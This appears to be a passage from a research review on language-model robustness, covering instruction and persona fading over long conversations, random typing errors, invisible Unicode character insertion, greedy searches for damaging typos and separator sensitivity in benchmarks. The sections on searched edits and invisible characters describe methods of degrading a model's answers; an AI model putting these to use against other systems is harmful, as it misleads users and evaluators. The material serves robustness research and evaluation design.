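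Li and colleagues suspected that instructions fade during a conversation because the model attends less to the system prompt. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They acknowledge that this drop is only correlated with the model's declining adherence to its instructions. Forcing the model to attend more to the system prompt made the instructions last longer, which supports their explanation. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, as did their two other methods, one of which repeated the system prompt.

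Lost attention to the role text can't be the full explanation, because injected roles fade too. In 18 conversations of 30 turns per condition, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues scored role expression from 0 to 3:

| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen, role vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Llama, role prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama, role vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |

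With the vector alone, there is no role text whose influence could fade, and the researchers added the vector again for every reply. The slower decline on Qwen could be due to chance. On Llama, the injected role was weak from the start, so it could not weaken as much.

These losses are small, but a study of much newer models found a large one. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who talks to a friend about school. Over 28 turns, the score for symptoms visible in the replies fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54. About 8 of those 20 points were lost by the second measurement, after turn 8.

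Repeating the full role text slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%. Leins and colleagues inserted each reminder for a single reply and then removed it, so a permanent reminder might work better. Their study covers one kind of character in one scenario, uses language models as judges, and has no human comparison. A person playing the same part might well mention fewer symptoms as the conversation went on.

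Explicit rules seem to last longer than a character. A rule such as "reply in French" applies equally to every reply, whereas a character has to show in what the model mentions. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), most recent models still obeyed a rule from the start of the conversation about 90% to 96% of the time over 12 turns, with no steady decline, although Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points by the end. Twelve turns may be too few to reveal a decline. *SEQUOR* (2026) used 50 turns and found that models obeyed even a single rule from the first turn less and less.

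### What fading means for tests with one question

The role experiments on MMLU and similar benchmarks put a single question directly after the role instruction, when the instruction's influence is probably strongest. This matches real use in software that sends a new system message with every question, as much of the code in *Prompts in the Wild* does. The measured effect may apply only to the first few replies of a chatbot that holds long conversations.

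In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how the effects of a role change over conversations of more than 100 rounds. They gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, cut the finished conversations at ten points and added test questions at each cut. As the conversations went on, the models kept to their characters less and answered more like the same models with no role. This happened faster when the user wanted help with tasks than when the user interviewed the character. At first, the models followed general instructions less well with a role than without one, but in the interviews this gap closed as the character faded.

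A single-question test is therefore likely to overstate both the harm and the benefit of a role in a long conversation. Most real conversations are far shorter than 100 rounds, so the early rounds matter most.

A long conversation can also make answers worse by itself. In the task conversations, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that later answers got worse both with and without a role. In an invented example, accuracy falls over 30 turns from 80% to 74% without a role and from 76% to 73% with one. Accuracy with the role has dropped three points, but the role's harm has shrunk from four points to one. An experiment needs all four numbers to separate the effect of the role from the effect of conversation length.

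Fading could do more damage when the system prompt contains a useful instruction, such as permission to return "None" when a question has no answer. If that instruction loses its influence, a chatbot could pass a test on single questions but still invent answers later in a conversation. The studies of long conversations measured role-play, rule-following and refusals of harmful requests, but not whether models still recognise unanswerable questions.

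## Random typing errors and inserted characters

Most experiments on users' typing errors scatter several errors at random through each question. The large performance losses they report therefore reflect careless typing rather than the effect of changing a single character.

### One wrong letter in every tenth word

Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: BoolQ, GSM8K, PIQA, and HellaSwag. In PIQA, the model picks the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short text. They put one error, either a wrong keystroke or a swap of two letters, into each of 10% of the words. For comparison, they also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a question without adding misspellings.

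The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | No errors | Fillers | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| PIQA | 50 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 61.6 | 61.8 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K | about 0 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 55.7 | 44.4 |

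Fillers made almost no difference to accuracy, so longer questions alone don't lower it. Qwen3.5-9B, the best of the four models on GSM8K, dropped from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swapped letters.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that typing errors harm multi-step arithmetic most. That is true in percentage points, but guessing limits how far accuracy can fall on the other benchmarks. Swapped letters removed 55% of the models' above-chance accuracy on PIQA, compared with 35% on GSM8K. With errors in 30% of the words, the models' average accuracy on PIQA was no better than chance.

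Results at the lowest error rate, 5% of words, allow a rough estimate of the effect of one edit. A GSM8K problem has around 45 to 50 words, so this rate damages two or three of them. Average accuracy fell by 6.7 points with wrong keys and 13.7 with swapped letters. If the damage grows in proportion to the number of errors, one wrong key lowers accuracy by about 3 points and one swap by about 6. None of these studies measured the effect of a single edit directly, and some of the loss comes from edits that changed a number in the problem.

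Where typing errors fall may matter as much as how many there are. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put typing errors into up to half of the words in MMLU questions, but not into the answer options, and tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy fell most for Phi-3.5-mini, by 10.6%. This is less than the average loss Zhu and colleagues found on PIQA after altering only a tenth of the words. Zhu and colleagues do not state whether their edits could fall on the answer options, which on PIQA and HellaSwag contain much of the text and sometimes differ by only a few words.

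Their own results also vary a great deal between experiments. Llama-3.1-8B took GSM8K with errors in 10% of the words at least four times:

| Experiment | Questions | No errors | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Test of prompt length | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Test of repairs | 100 | 81% | 65% | 67% |
| Replacement of embeddings | 100 | 80% | 42% | – |

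Swapped letters lowered the model's score by 28 points in one experiment and 1 point in another. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues mention that the repair experiments used different questions and prompt templates, but they don't explain the gap between the first two rows. Some detail of the set-up, such as the wording around the problem or which words could contain an error, must have a large effect. Their main finding that typing errors reduce accuracy is believable, since every model did worse on every benchmark, but the sizes of the drops don't reliably predict how much accuracy would fall in another application.

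### Errors that change a number

Zhu and colleagues define their edits as changes that preserve the intended meaning of a prompt. This usually holds for misspelled words, but not for numbers, where an edit can change the correct answer.

Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the original GSM8K problem and then received it with swapped letters. The answer became wrong in 77% of cases when a swap changed a number, compared with 33% when no number changed. If a problem contains three numbers and each has a 10% chance of being edited, 27% of such problems will contain an altered number. At these rates, they would account for nearly half of the answers that become wrong. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been correct for the altered problem. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many, although they could have recalculated the answers.

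Altered numbers could also explain why swapped characters did almost twice as much harm as wrong keys on GSM8K, but about the same harm on the three benchmarks without arithmetic. The contrast is sharper in larger models, which Zhu and colleagues tested on 100 questions per benchmark. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 1 to 4 points from wrong keys and 13 to 18 from swaps. These models may recover nearly all misspelled words but have no way to recover an altered number. This explanation holds only if the wrong-key edits mostly left digits unchanged, which the paper does not report.

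In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) deliberately left numbers unchanged and edited only words of three or more letters in GSM8K problems. No single type of edit lowered accuracy by more than 40%, even when every eligible word contained one. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, swaps in 30% of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 16.3%. This comparison also suggests that edits to numbers contribute to the loss of accuracy, though the difference in results may partly reflect the models' different sizes.

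The 33% of answers lost without any change to a number is still a lot, though part of it is probably ordinary variation in the model's answers. Counting lost answers the same way for questions with fillers would show how much.

Zhu and colleagues also varied which part of a problem they damaged, using GSM-IC, a collection of GSM8K problems with an irrelevant sentence added to each. Swaps in the part needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21 points, while swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be chance. Typing errors evidently lower accuracy mainly by damaging information the model needs. However, the needed part includes the numbers, and changing a number can change the correct answer, which probably inflates the 21-point drop too.

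Having people read the damaged questions would show how often the meaning survives. Zhu and colleagues did not do this, but *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), which combines typing errors with imitations of learners' English, includes such a check. It treats its heaviest setting as a stress test and warns that readers may no longer be able to recover information the task requires.

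### Does reasoning make it worse?

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this reasoning amplifies the damage from typing errors, even though it might give the model time to work out garbled words. When they tested GPT-5.4 with wrong-key errors, its average accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high.

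An appendix shows that this is based on little data. The table gives the net number of correct answers lost out of 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Wrong keys, no reasoning | Wrong keys, reasoning | Swaps, no reasoning | Swaps, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | 3 gained | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| All 400 | 37 | 59 | 20 | 35 |

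Wrong-key typing errors caused a loss of 22 more correct answers with reasoning than without, and 17 of those came from HellaSwag. On PIQA, the loss was half as large with reasoning as without. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures. At least 96 answers switched, so if the switches with and without reasoning are independent, the difference of 22 has a standard deviation of about 10 or more, which makes it statistically borderline at best.

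Samples of 100 can be noisy. When GPT-4o answered GSM8K problems directly, without working, it got 42 right with no typing errors and 50 right with wrong keys, though the errors surely did not improve its arithmetic. On the other three benchmarks together, GPT-4o got 29 fewer answers right with wrong keys when it answered directly and 17 fewer when it reasoned step by step, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-5.4.

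Reasoning improves accuracy in tests with much larger samples. Zhuo and colleagues edited 30% of the eligible words in about 1,300 GSM8K problems, making four edits in each word. Qwen3-30B solved 48.2% of these problems with its reasoning mode off and 61.6% with it on. Without reasoning, it solved 94.1% of the undamaged problems, so higher accuracy on undamaged problems can explain at most 6 of the 13 points gained. This result covers only one model and one benchmark, but it is better evidence than the appendix on GPT-5.4. Users' typing errors do not yet give developers a good reason to turn reasoning off.

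GPT-5.4 is also the newest model that Zhu and colleagues tested. They did not test any Claude or Gemini models, or later OpenAI models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Broken tokens and attention

Zhu and colleagues propose that typos cause errors by diverting a model's attention. In their account, the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data, and these pieces draw a large share of its attention. The model then gets less information from the words that matter and wrong information from the pieces. In one GSM8K problem, wrong-key typos increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The broken pieces received 67% of the attention in the layers examined, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 instead of 14.

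That example is extreme. When 10% of the words contained wrong keys, the broken pieces received an average of 8% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B, hardly more than their share of the text. Correctly spelled words in the same places would also have received some attention. In a check that Zhu and colleagues made for another experiment, the share of attention was 7.9% in the original text and 12.1% in the damaged text, so the errors shifted about four percentage points of the attention.

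Attention on broken pieces also doesn't predict how much accuracy falls. When 10% of the words had swapped letters, this attention was three times as high in Qwen3.5-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, yet both models lost 28 points on GSM8K. Within Llama-3.1-8B, it was higher on BoolQ than on GSM8K, but accuracy fell far more on GSM8K. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's attention to unusual tokens, accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points. They reasonably conclude that the model uses the pieces to recover the intended word.

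They then tried to undo the two kinds of damage separately. They ran each model on the original and damaged versions of 100 GSM8K problems and matched up the tokens of the two versions. Next they reran the damaged version with the attention, the content of the tokens (their embeddings), or both copied from the original run. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of correct answers gained or lost.

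| Model | Lost to swapped letters | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Restoring only the attention made results worse in every model, though not significantly in Mistral. The model then attends to the right position, but the word there is still corrupted. Restoring only the content clearly helped just one model, while restoring both helped three. Zhu and colleagues infer that the two kinds of damage depend on each other, so repairing only one will fail.

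The copying probably also did some harm. Giving the models the original tokens returned all four to their original accuracy, but copying both attention and content did not do this for any of them, and Qwen gave fewer correct answers than before the copying. The damaged text has more tokens than the original, so the copied parts never fit exactly. Copying attention between two correctly spelled versions of a problem would show how much the procedure lowers accuracy when there is nothing to repair.

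Zhu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of broken words from that of added length. With token counts roughly matched, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with neutral padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters, so padding did more harm than swaps. The gap between padding and wrong keys is a net ten questions out of 500, which is statistically significant only if about 25 or fewer answers switched between right and wrong. The near-zero effect of fillers in the main experiment is much better evidence that added length doesn't matter.

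### Splitting words without misspelling them

A typing error makes some of a word's letters wrong and also changes how the tokenizer splits the word. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* separates these two changes by comparing typos with edits that only re-split the text. Zhuo and colleagues did something similar when they fed models correctly spelled GSM8K problems with every character as its own token.

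| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |

This hurt small models but had little effect on large ones. When Zhuo and colleagues instead split each word in two at a random position, the two largest models in the table lost less than one point.

Splitting every word into characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 13 points. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, misspelling a tenth of the words lowered the same model's score on the same benchmark by 18 to 28 points. The prompts differed, and the losses in that paper vary between experiments, but the comparison suggests that broken tokens are not the main cause of the losses from misspelling. If they were, splitting every word should have lowered the score far more.

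Zhu and colleagues added simulated errors from text-scanning software to 20% of the words in GSM8K problems. This produced about three times as many new tokens as swapping letters in 10% of the words, but Llama-3.3-70B still solved 93% of the problems, compared with 79% for the swaps and 95% with no errors. They attribute this to scanning errors producing word pieces that are familiar to the model. That could be right, but they don't separately measure how familiar the pieces are.

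Zhuo and colleagues found clearer evidence that splitting text into the wrong tokens lowers accuracy more than splitting it into many tokens. When they inserted a capital A after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two As. The tokenizer had merged many of the single As with neighbouring letters into new tokens. When they forced every character into its own token, inserting one A no longer lowered accuracy more than inserting two.

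In most of their experiments, Zhuo and colleagues used invisible characters instead. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 invisible variation selectors, which control how software displays the preceding symbol. They inserted a random variation selector after every character, including spaces. The problem looks unchanged to a person, but the model receives single letters separated by meaningless tokens.

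DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. Qwen3-30B's fell to 57.5% with reasoning and 43.4% without, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell to 10.0%. With two insertions after each character, Qwen3-30B without reasoning solved 4.7% of the problems. When all the inserted characters were the same, it solved 67.1%, compared with 2.2% for a random mix of all 256 characters at the same strength. So the model can learn to skip a repeated character but struggles when the inserted characters vary.

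DeepSeek's result therefore shows that a strong model can read text when half of the characters are noise, but the result doesn't extend to every model or to longer texts. Zhuo and colleagues put a story about an arcade game before each problem and inserted invisible characters into both. With the longest story, a couple of hundred words, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2%. The story had almost no effect without the insertions.

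Qwen3-30B without reasoning still solved 40.7% of the problems when the letters of every eligible word were in random order, as in "tsolb of uelb frebi" for "bolts of blue fiber". With four typing errors in every word, it solved 1.1%. Shuffling keeps all the letters, while typing errors delete some and replace others. Accuracy seems to depend most on whether the text still contains enough information to identify the word, which also fits the results on altered numbers.

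### Japanese, Chinese and legal questions

A single typing error can do more damage in Japanese than in English because people commonly type the sound of a word in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. If someone types "sanak" for "sanka" (participation), the software produces two unrelated characters and a stray k. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) imitated such errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters. They edited about 10% of the eligible text in each question and left the answer options unchanged.

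Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% when keystrokes were swapped and to 54.2% when they were wrong. Accuracy on everyday knowledge fell by about 11 points. Choosing the wrong one of several words that sound alike lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", and the model still identified the right game console, presumably because the rest of the sentence gave it enough information.

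Two other types of error had no measurable effect: Latin words that the software had partly converted to Japanese, and letters and digits in a wider form. Mibayashi and Ohshima interpret this as robustness to harmless variations. But only questions that contain Latin letters or digits can have these errors, and several models scored exactly the same on the everyday questions with and without them, so many of those questions may not have changed.

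Zhu and colleagues replaced characters in Chinese arithmetic problems with their neighbours in the Unicode table, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 94% to 64%. This is not a realistic typing error. A Chinese character often stands for a whole word, and its neighbour in the table may mean something unrelated, so the 30-point loss is not comparable with the loss from a wrong letter in English.

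Typing errors are a practical concern in law, where people without a lawyer may describe their problem to a chatbot in a hurry. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks don't show this problem because experts write the questions. When they added errors to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, three small OpenAI models became less accurate, although more errors did not always mean a lower score. The ranking of the models also changed, but with 100 questions that could easily be chance, and Lou and Shin call the evidence preliminary. GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", so noticing an error is evidently not enough to prevent a mistake.

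Their errors are also very dense. The lightest setting is one error in every four words, and the example they print for it has errors in six of the first thirteen words. One of these turns "not" into "nt" in an instruction to select the statements that do not apply, so a reader who misses that word will select the statements that do apply.

Results on other benchmarks are less consistent. Kodavali and Singh found no clear trend on GPQA, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, two small Gemma models scored slightly higher with typing errors than without. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of GPQA's questions outweighs the effect of the errors. A simpler explanation is that small models score not far above guessing on such hard questions, so they have little accuracy to lose.

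### Repairing the question, or telling the model about the errors

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the question before the model answers it, using Llama-3.1-8B and 100 questions per benchmark. The first row of the table gives the correct answers lost to the errors, and the other rows give the change each remedy made.

| | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swaps |
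|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to the errors | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning that the text is noisy | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Model corrects the text first | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

The spell-checker's effects are all small enough to be due to chance. It can also introduce new errors by replacing a misspelled word with the wrong dictionary word. The replacement removes the misspelling that could have signaled an error to the model.

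When Llama corrected the text itself, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% and 11%. Zhu and colleagues explain that it rewrote parts of the passage on which the answer depended. That can't be the full explanation, because a model guessing yes or no without a usable passage would still be right about half the time. To score 13%, it must have answered systematically wrongly or failed to give a yes or no that the scoring program recognised. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B as the corrector, accuracy did not collapse, and correction recovered all of the loss from wrong keys on BoolQ but none of it in the other three cases.

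Zhu and colleagues also built a program that looks for damaged words and replaces each with a similar word from a fixed vocabulary. The program found most of the damaged words but restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and up to a quarter of its repairs were false. It did not significantly improve accuracy for any combination of model and benchmark.

They did recover accuracy fully by putting back the original tokens, which requires knowing the original text. But a model with the original tokens has the original question, so it would recover no matter what the errors had done. The result therefore does not support their conclusion that the errors damage only the model's input and leave its reasoning intact. Their partial repair is more informative. Replacing about three embeddings per problem with similar ones from the original text raised accuracy from 42% to 52%, compared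 with 80% for undamaged problems.

A developer can also warn the model that the text may contain errors, but this lowered accuracy in all four cases in the table. A similar instruction helped considerably when Zhuo and colleagues tested invisible characters. They told Qwen3-30B that the problem contained many invisible, meaningless characters and told it to remove them, understand the text and then answer. Without reasoning, its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% with this instruction and to 78.8% with a worked example instead. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example.

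The kind of damage probably explains much of the difference. Behind the invisible characters, every letter and digit is still there, so a model that knows what to remove can recover the exact problem. After a typing error, it has to guess. Zhuo and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B by telling it to rewrite damaged problems before solving them:

| Damage to eligible words | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
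|---|---|---|---|
| Letters shuffled in 30% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| Letters shuffled in 50% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Four typing errors in each of 30% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Four typing errors in each of 50% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |

An instruction to rewrite the problem helped with shuffled letters, where no letters are missing, but not with typing errors. With errors in 30% of the words, Qwen wrote out a corrected problem nearly every time without being told to. It solved 70% of the problems it restored correctly and 4% of those it restored wrongly. The instruction adds little when the model already rewrites the problem and fails because letters are missing.

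This explains why a warning might not help with typing errors, but not why it would make the results worse. Perhaps the warning made Llama-3.1-8B treat correct words as errors, or answer in a form that the scoring program missed. Zhu and colleagues do not print its wording, so it may also have been vaguer than the instruction from Zhuo and colleagues, who named the noise and told the model what to do about it. The losses of 4 and 7 answers on GSM8K could be chance, but the loss of 15 on BoolQ probably isn't.

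Testing the same warning on unaltered questions would narrow down the possible explanations, but Zhu and colleagues do not report this test. If accuracy also fell on those questions, the warning itself would be harmful, and a developer who added it to every request would make answers worse for users who type carefully. Zhuo and colleagues put their instruction in the user's message, directly before the problem, so it is also unknown whether it would work as well in a system prompt.

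## Small edits chosen to cause errors

Most random typos do little damage because they land on words that hardly matter, but a search can find the few that do much more damage.

### How a greedy search works

A greedy search builds a damaging edit one small change at a time:

1. List many candidate edits, each of which changes the question in one place.
2. Score each candidate by how far it lowers the probability that the model gives the correct answer.
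3. Keep the worst candidate and start again from the edited question.

In an invented example, a baker sells 12 rolls each morning and twice as many each evening, and the model has to work out the daily total. It gives the correct answer, 36, with 80% probability. The search tries five typing errors.

| Candidate edit | Probability of the correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| "bakre" for "baker" | 81% | +1 |
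| "mornng" for "morning" | 80% | 0 |
| "rols" for "rolls" | 79% | −1 |
| "evenign" for "evening" | 78% | −2 |
| "twcie" for "twice" | 62% | −18 |

The search keeps "twcie", which lowers the score by 18 points. If a user makes one of these five errors by accident, the score falls by 4 points on average, and four of the five errors lower it by 2 points or less. The gap between the worst loss and the average loss tends to grow with the number of candidates, since an extra candidate can increase the worst loss but can't reduce it.

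In the second round, the greedy search keeps "twcie" and looks for another error to add. It can therefore miss a pair of errors that is harmful only in combination, so a more thorough attacker might do more damage.

The probabilities in this example are exact, but an attacker who sees only the model's answers has to estimate them from a few tries. Any edit the search finds therefore needs a fresh test. An edit to a single question can be tested by asking the edited question again, while an edit to text that many questions share, such as an instruction, has to be tested on new questions.

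### One searched character in a maths problem

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a single changed character. It allowed four kinds of typing error: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving out a letter and adding a space. In each round, a program used the model's internal calculations to find the most influential words, tried random errors in them and kept one.

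Unusually, the program looked for edits that raised the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question," rather than edits that lowered the probability of the correct answer. This probably weakened the attack, because the edit that most encourages a refusal may not be the one that most harms the model's arithmetic. But it also makes the results easier to trust. The search never checked whether the model's answers were right, so it could not pick out edits that led to a wrong answer only by chance, as an attack with ten tries can.

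The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Gan and colleagues searched directly for edits on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and tested the other models with the edits found on Mistral.

| Model | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
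| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT (100 problems) | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 (100 problems) | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

With one edit, Mistral's accuracy fell by 5.1 points, a net loss of about 67 of the 1,319 problems. That drop is too large to plausibly be chance, since z would be about 3.9 even if 300 answers had switched between right and wrong. Gemma-7B lost only 1.2 points, or about 16 problems, which could be chance. Each edit started from the original question, unlike the "assists" and "assist" pair in the ChatGPT study, so Mistral's drop is evidence that one character can matter. But the models are old, and Mistral solved fewer than half of the problems even without edits.

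Gan and colleagues also tested random errors. Four such errors lowered Mistral's accuracy from 43.7% to 39.2%, a slightly smaller drop than a single error chosen by search caused. They changed the accuracy of Gemma-7B and Vicuna-33B by less than a percentage point. The harm per error was smaller than the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest for GSM8K, perhaps because a doubled letter or an extra space damages a word less than a wrong letter does.

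Later papers sometimes omit this distinction. For example, *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) cites Mistral's five-point loss as the effect of a single-character change, without mentioning that a search had picked the character.

The edits also harmed models that weren't used to find them. Four edits found on Mistral lowered Vicuna-33B's score by 11.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for four random errors. Each edit applies to only one question, so testing on other models is the closest equivalent to testing on new data. Either the models share the same weaknesses, or the edits remove information any reader would need.

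Gan and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation, because they checked meaning only by measuring how many words the two versions shared. The overlap stayed above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing one word can change a question's meaning. In one of their examples from MMLU, the model has to pick the property that an objective should *not* have. The right answer is "Broad", but the search changed the option "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound", which isn't a property of good objectives either. Most readers would guess the original word, but someone who took the text literally could defend the wrong option. The most common edit, however, was an extra space, which rarely changes the meaning. Having people solve the edited problems would show which explanation is right.

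GPT-4 lost one point with one edit and seven points with eight edits. The seven-point loss is too large to support Gan and colleagues' conclusion that typing errors have negligible influence on a model whose comprehension is similar to a person's. These edits also came from a search on a much weaker model, and a search on GPT-4 itself might well have found more harmful edits.

### Confident decisions that one typing error changes

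Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, counted how many typing errors it takes to change a model's decision. They studied two models that receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing anything. Laya is open, and they attacked its small multilingual version, which has 322 million parameters. Jev is available only through its vendor. The models had to recognise what someone wants from a digital assistant, given five options.

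The attack used a greedy search that repeatedly added the typing error that most lowered the probability of Laya's original decision. The table shows how many of 200 Portuguese requests received a different decision after each error. The results in English were similar.

| Version of Laya | One error | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| After further training on Portuguese requests | 27.5% | 59% | 77.5% |

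In an English example, the version with further training classified "open temperature" as a question about the weather, with a probability of 0.9993. When the search changed the request to "open temprature", the model classified it as a request to play music. People can easily read the printed examples, which Brom and Weigang selected by a rule they had fixed before seeing them. Laya doesn't pick tokens at random, so these changes don't result from random sampling, unlike those in the attacks on ChatGPT.

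Brom and Weigang tested random errors separately, on 1,000 requests in each language. With errors in 10% of the words, the accuracy of Laya with further training fell from 97.3% to 94.4% in Portuguese and from 97.3% to 94.9% in English. The accuracy of Jev, which they did not attack, fell from 95.0% to 93.9% in Portuguese and from 96.1% to 94.7% in English.

The attack and noise figures can't be compared directly, so they don't establish that choosing an error by search makes it ten times as harmful as a random one. The attack figures count every changed decision, including any that changed from wrong to right, while the noise figures give the net loss of accuracy. Also, if each word has a 10% chance of containing an error, 43% of eight-word requests contain none. Putting exactly one random error into each of the 200 attacked requests would give a direct comparison.

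Among the decisions that the attack changed, the median probability of the original decision was 0.9999, so a developer can't use a high probability to identify which decisions would survive a typing error. The result doesn't show that confident decisions are especially fragile, because nearly all of the model's decisions were confident. On the 1,000 Portuguese requests, Laya with further training gave 896 of its answers a probability of at least 0.97.

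Random noise alone can cause problems for a developer who lets software skip human review when the model is confident enough. Brom and Weigang used clean requests to set the confidence threshold so that at least 95% of automatic decisions would be right. In 11 of 12 conditions with typing errors and other noise, Laya with further training nearly always missed this target. Its accuracy fell by only a few points, but it made many of the new mistakes with high confidence.

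Adding random noise to half of the training requests raised accuracy on noisy text by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, with no measurable loss on clean text. This is an easy way to improve accuracy for ordinary users, but it is little evidence of protection against edits chosen to cause errors, because a model can become more accurate on average and still have a few very damaging edits that a search could find.

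### The character between examples

Many benchmark prompts show the model several solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates these examples. They tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a question mark.

This is a choice of format rather than an edit to a question. The wording of the examples and the question stays the same, so the correct answer can't have changed. Whoever builds the prompt chooses the separator once for all questions, and a user's typing error can't alter it. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy on MMLU, and the standard deviation across the 30 separators. (For Qwen, the lowest figure comes from the full results, because the paper's summary overlooks it.)

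| Model | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (line break) | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% ($) | 65.0% (!) | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) | 8.8 |

The gap between the best and worst of 30 separators exaggerates the typical effect, as the searched dates did. Gemma's accuracy on CommonsenseQA varied by 16 points, but only because the question mark gave 65.0%, while the other 29 separators gave between 79.0% and 81.4%. For GPT-4o on MMLU, 27 of the 30 separators gave between 65% and 79%. The standard deviation is a better guide for someone who picks a separator without testing it, and it is still large on MMLU, at 4 to 9 points.

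The question mark gave the lowest score in 6 of the 13 combinations of model and benchmark. It comes directly after the answer to each example, so the prompt contains text like "Answer: B?", which looks like doubt. Some separators may therefore add meaning, even though they are meant only to mark a boundary.

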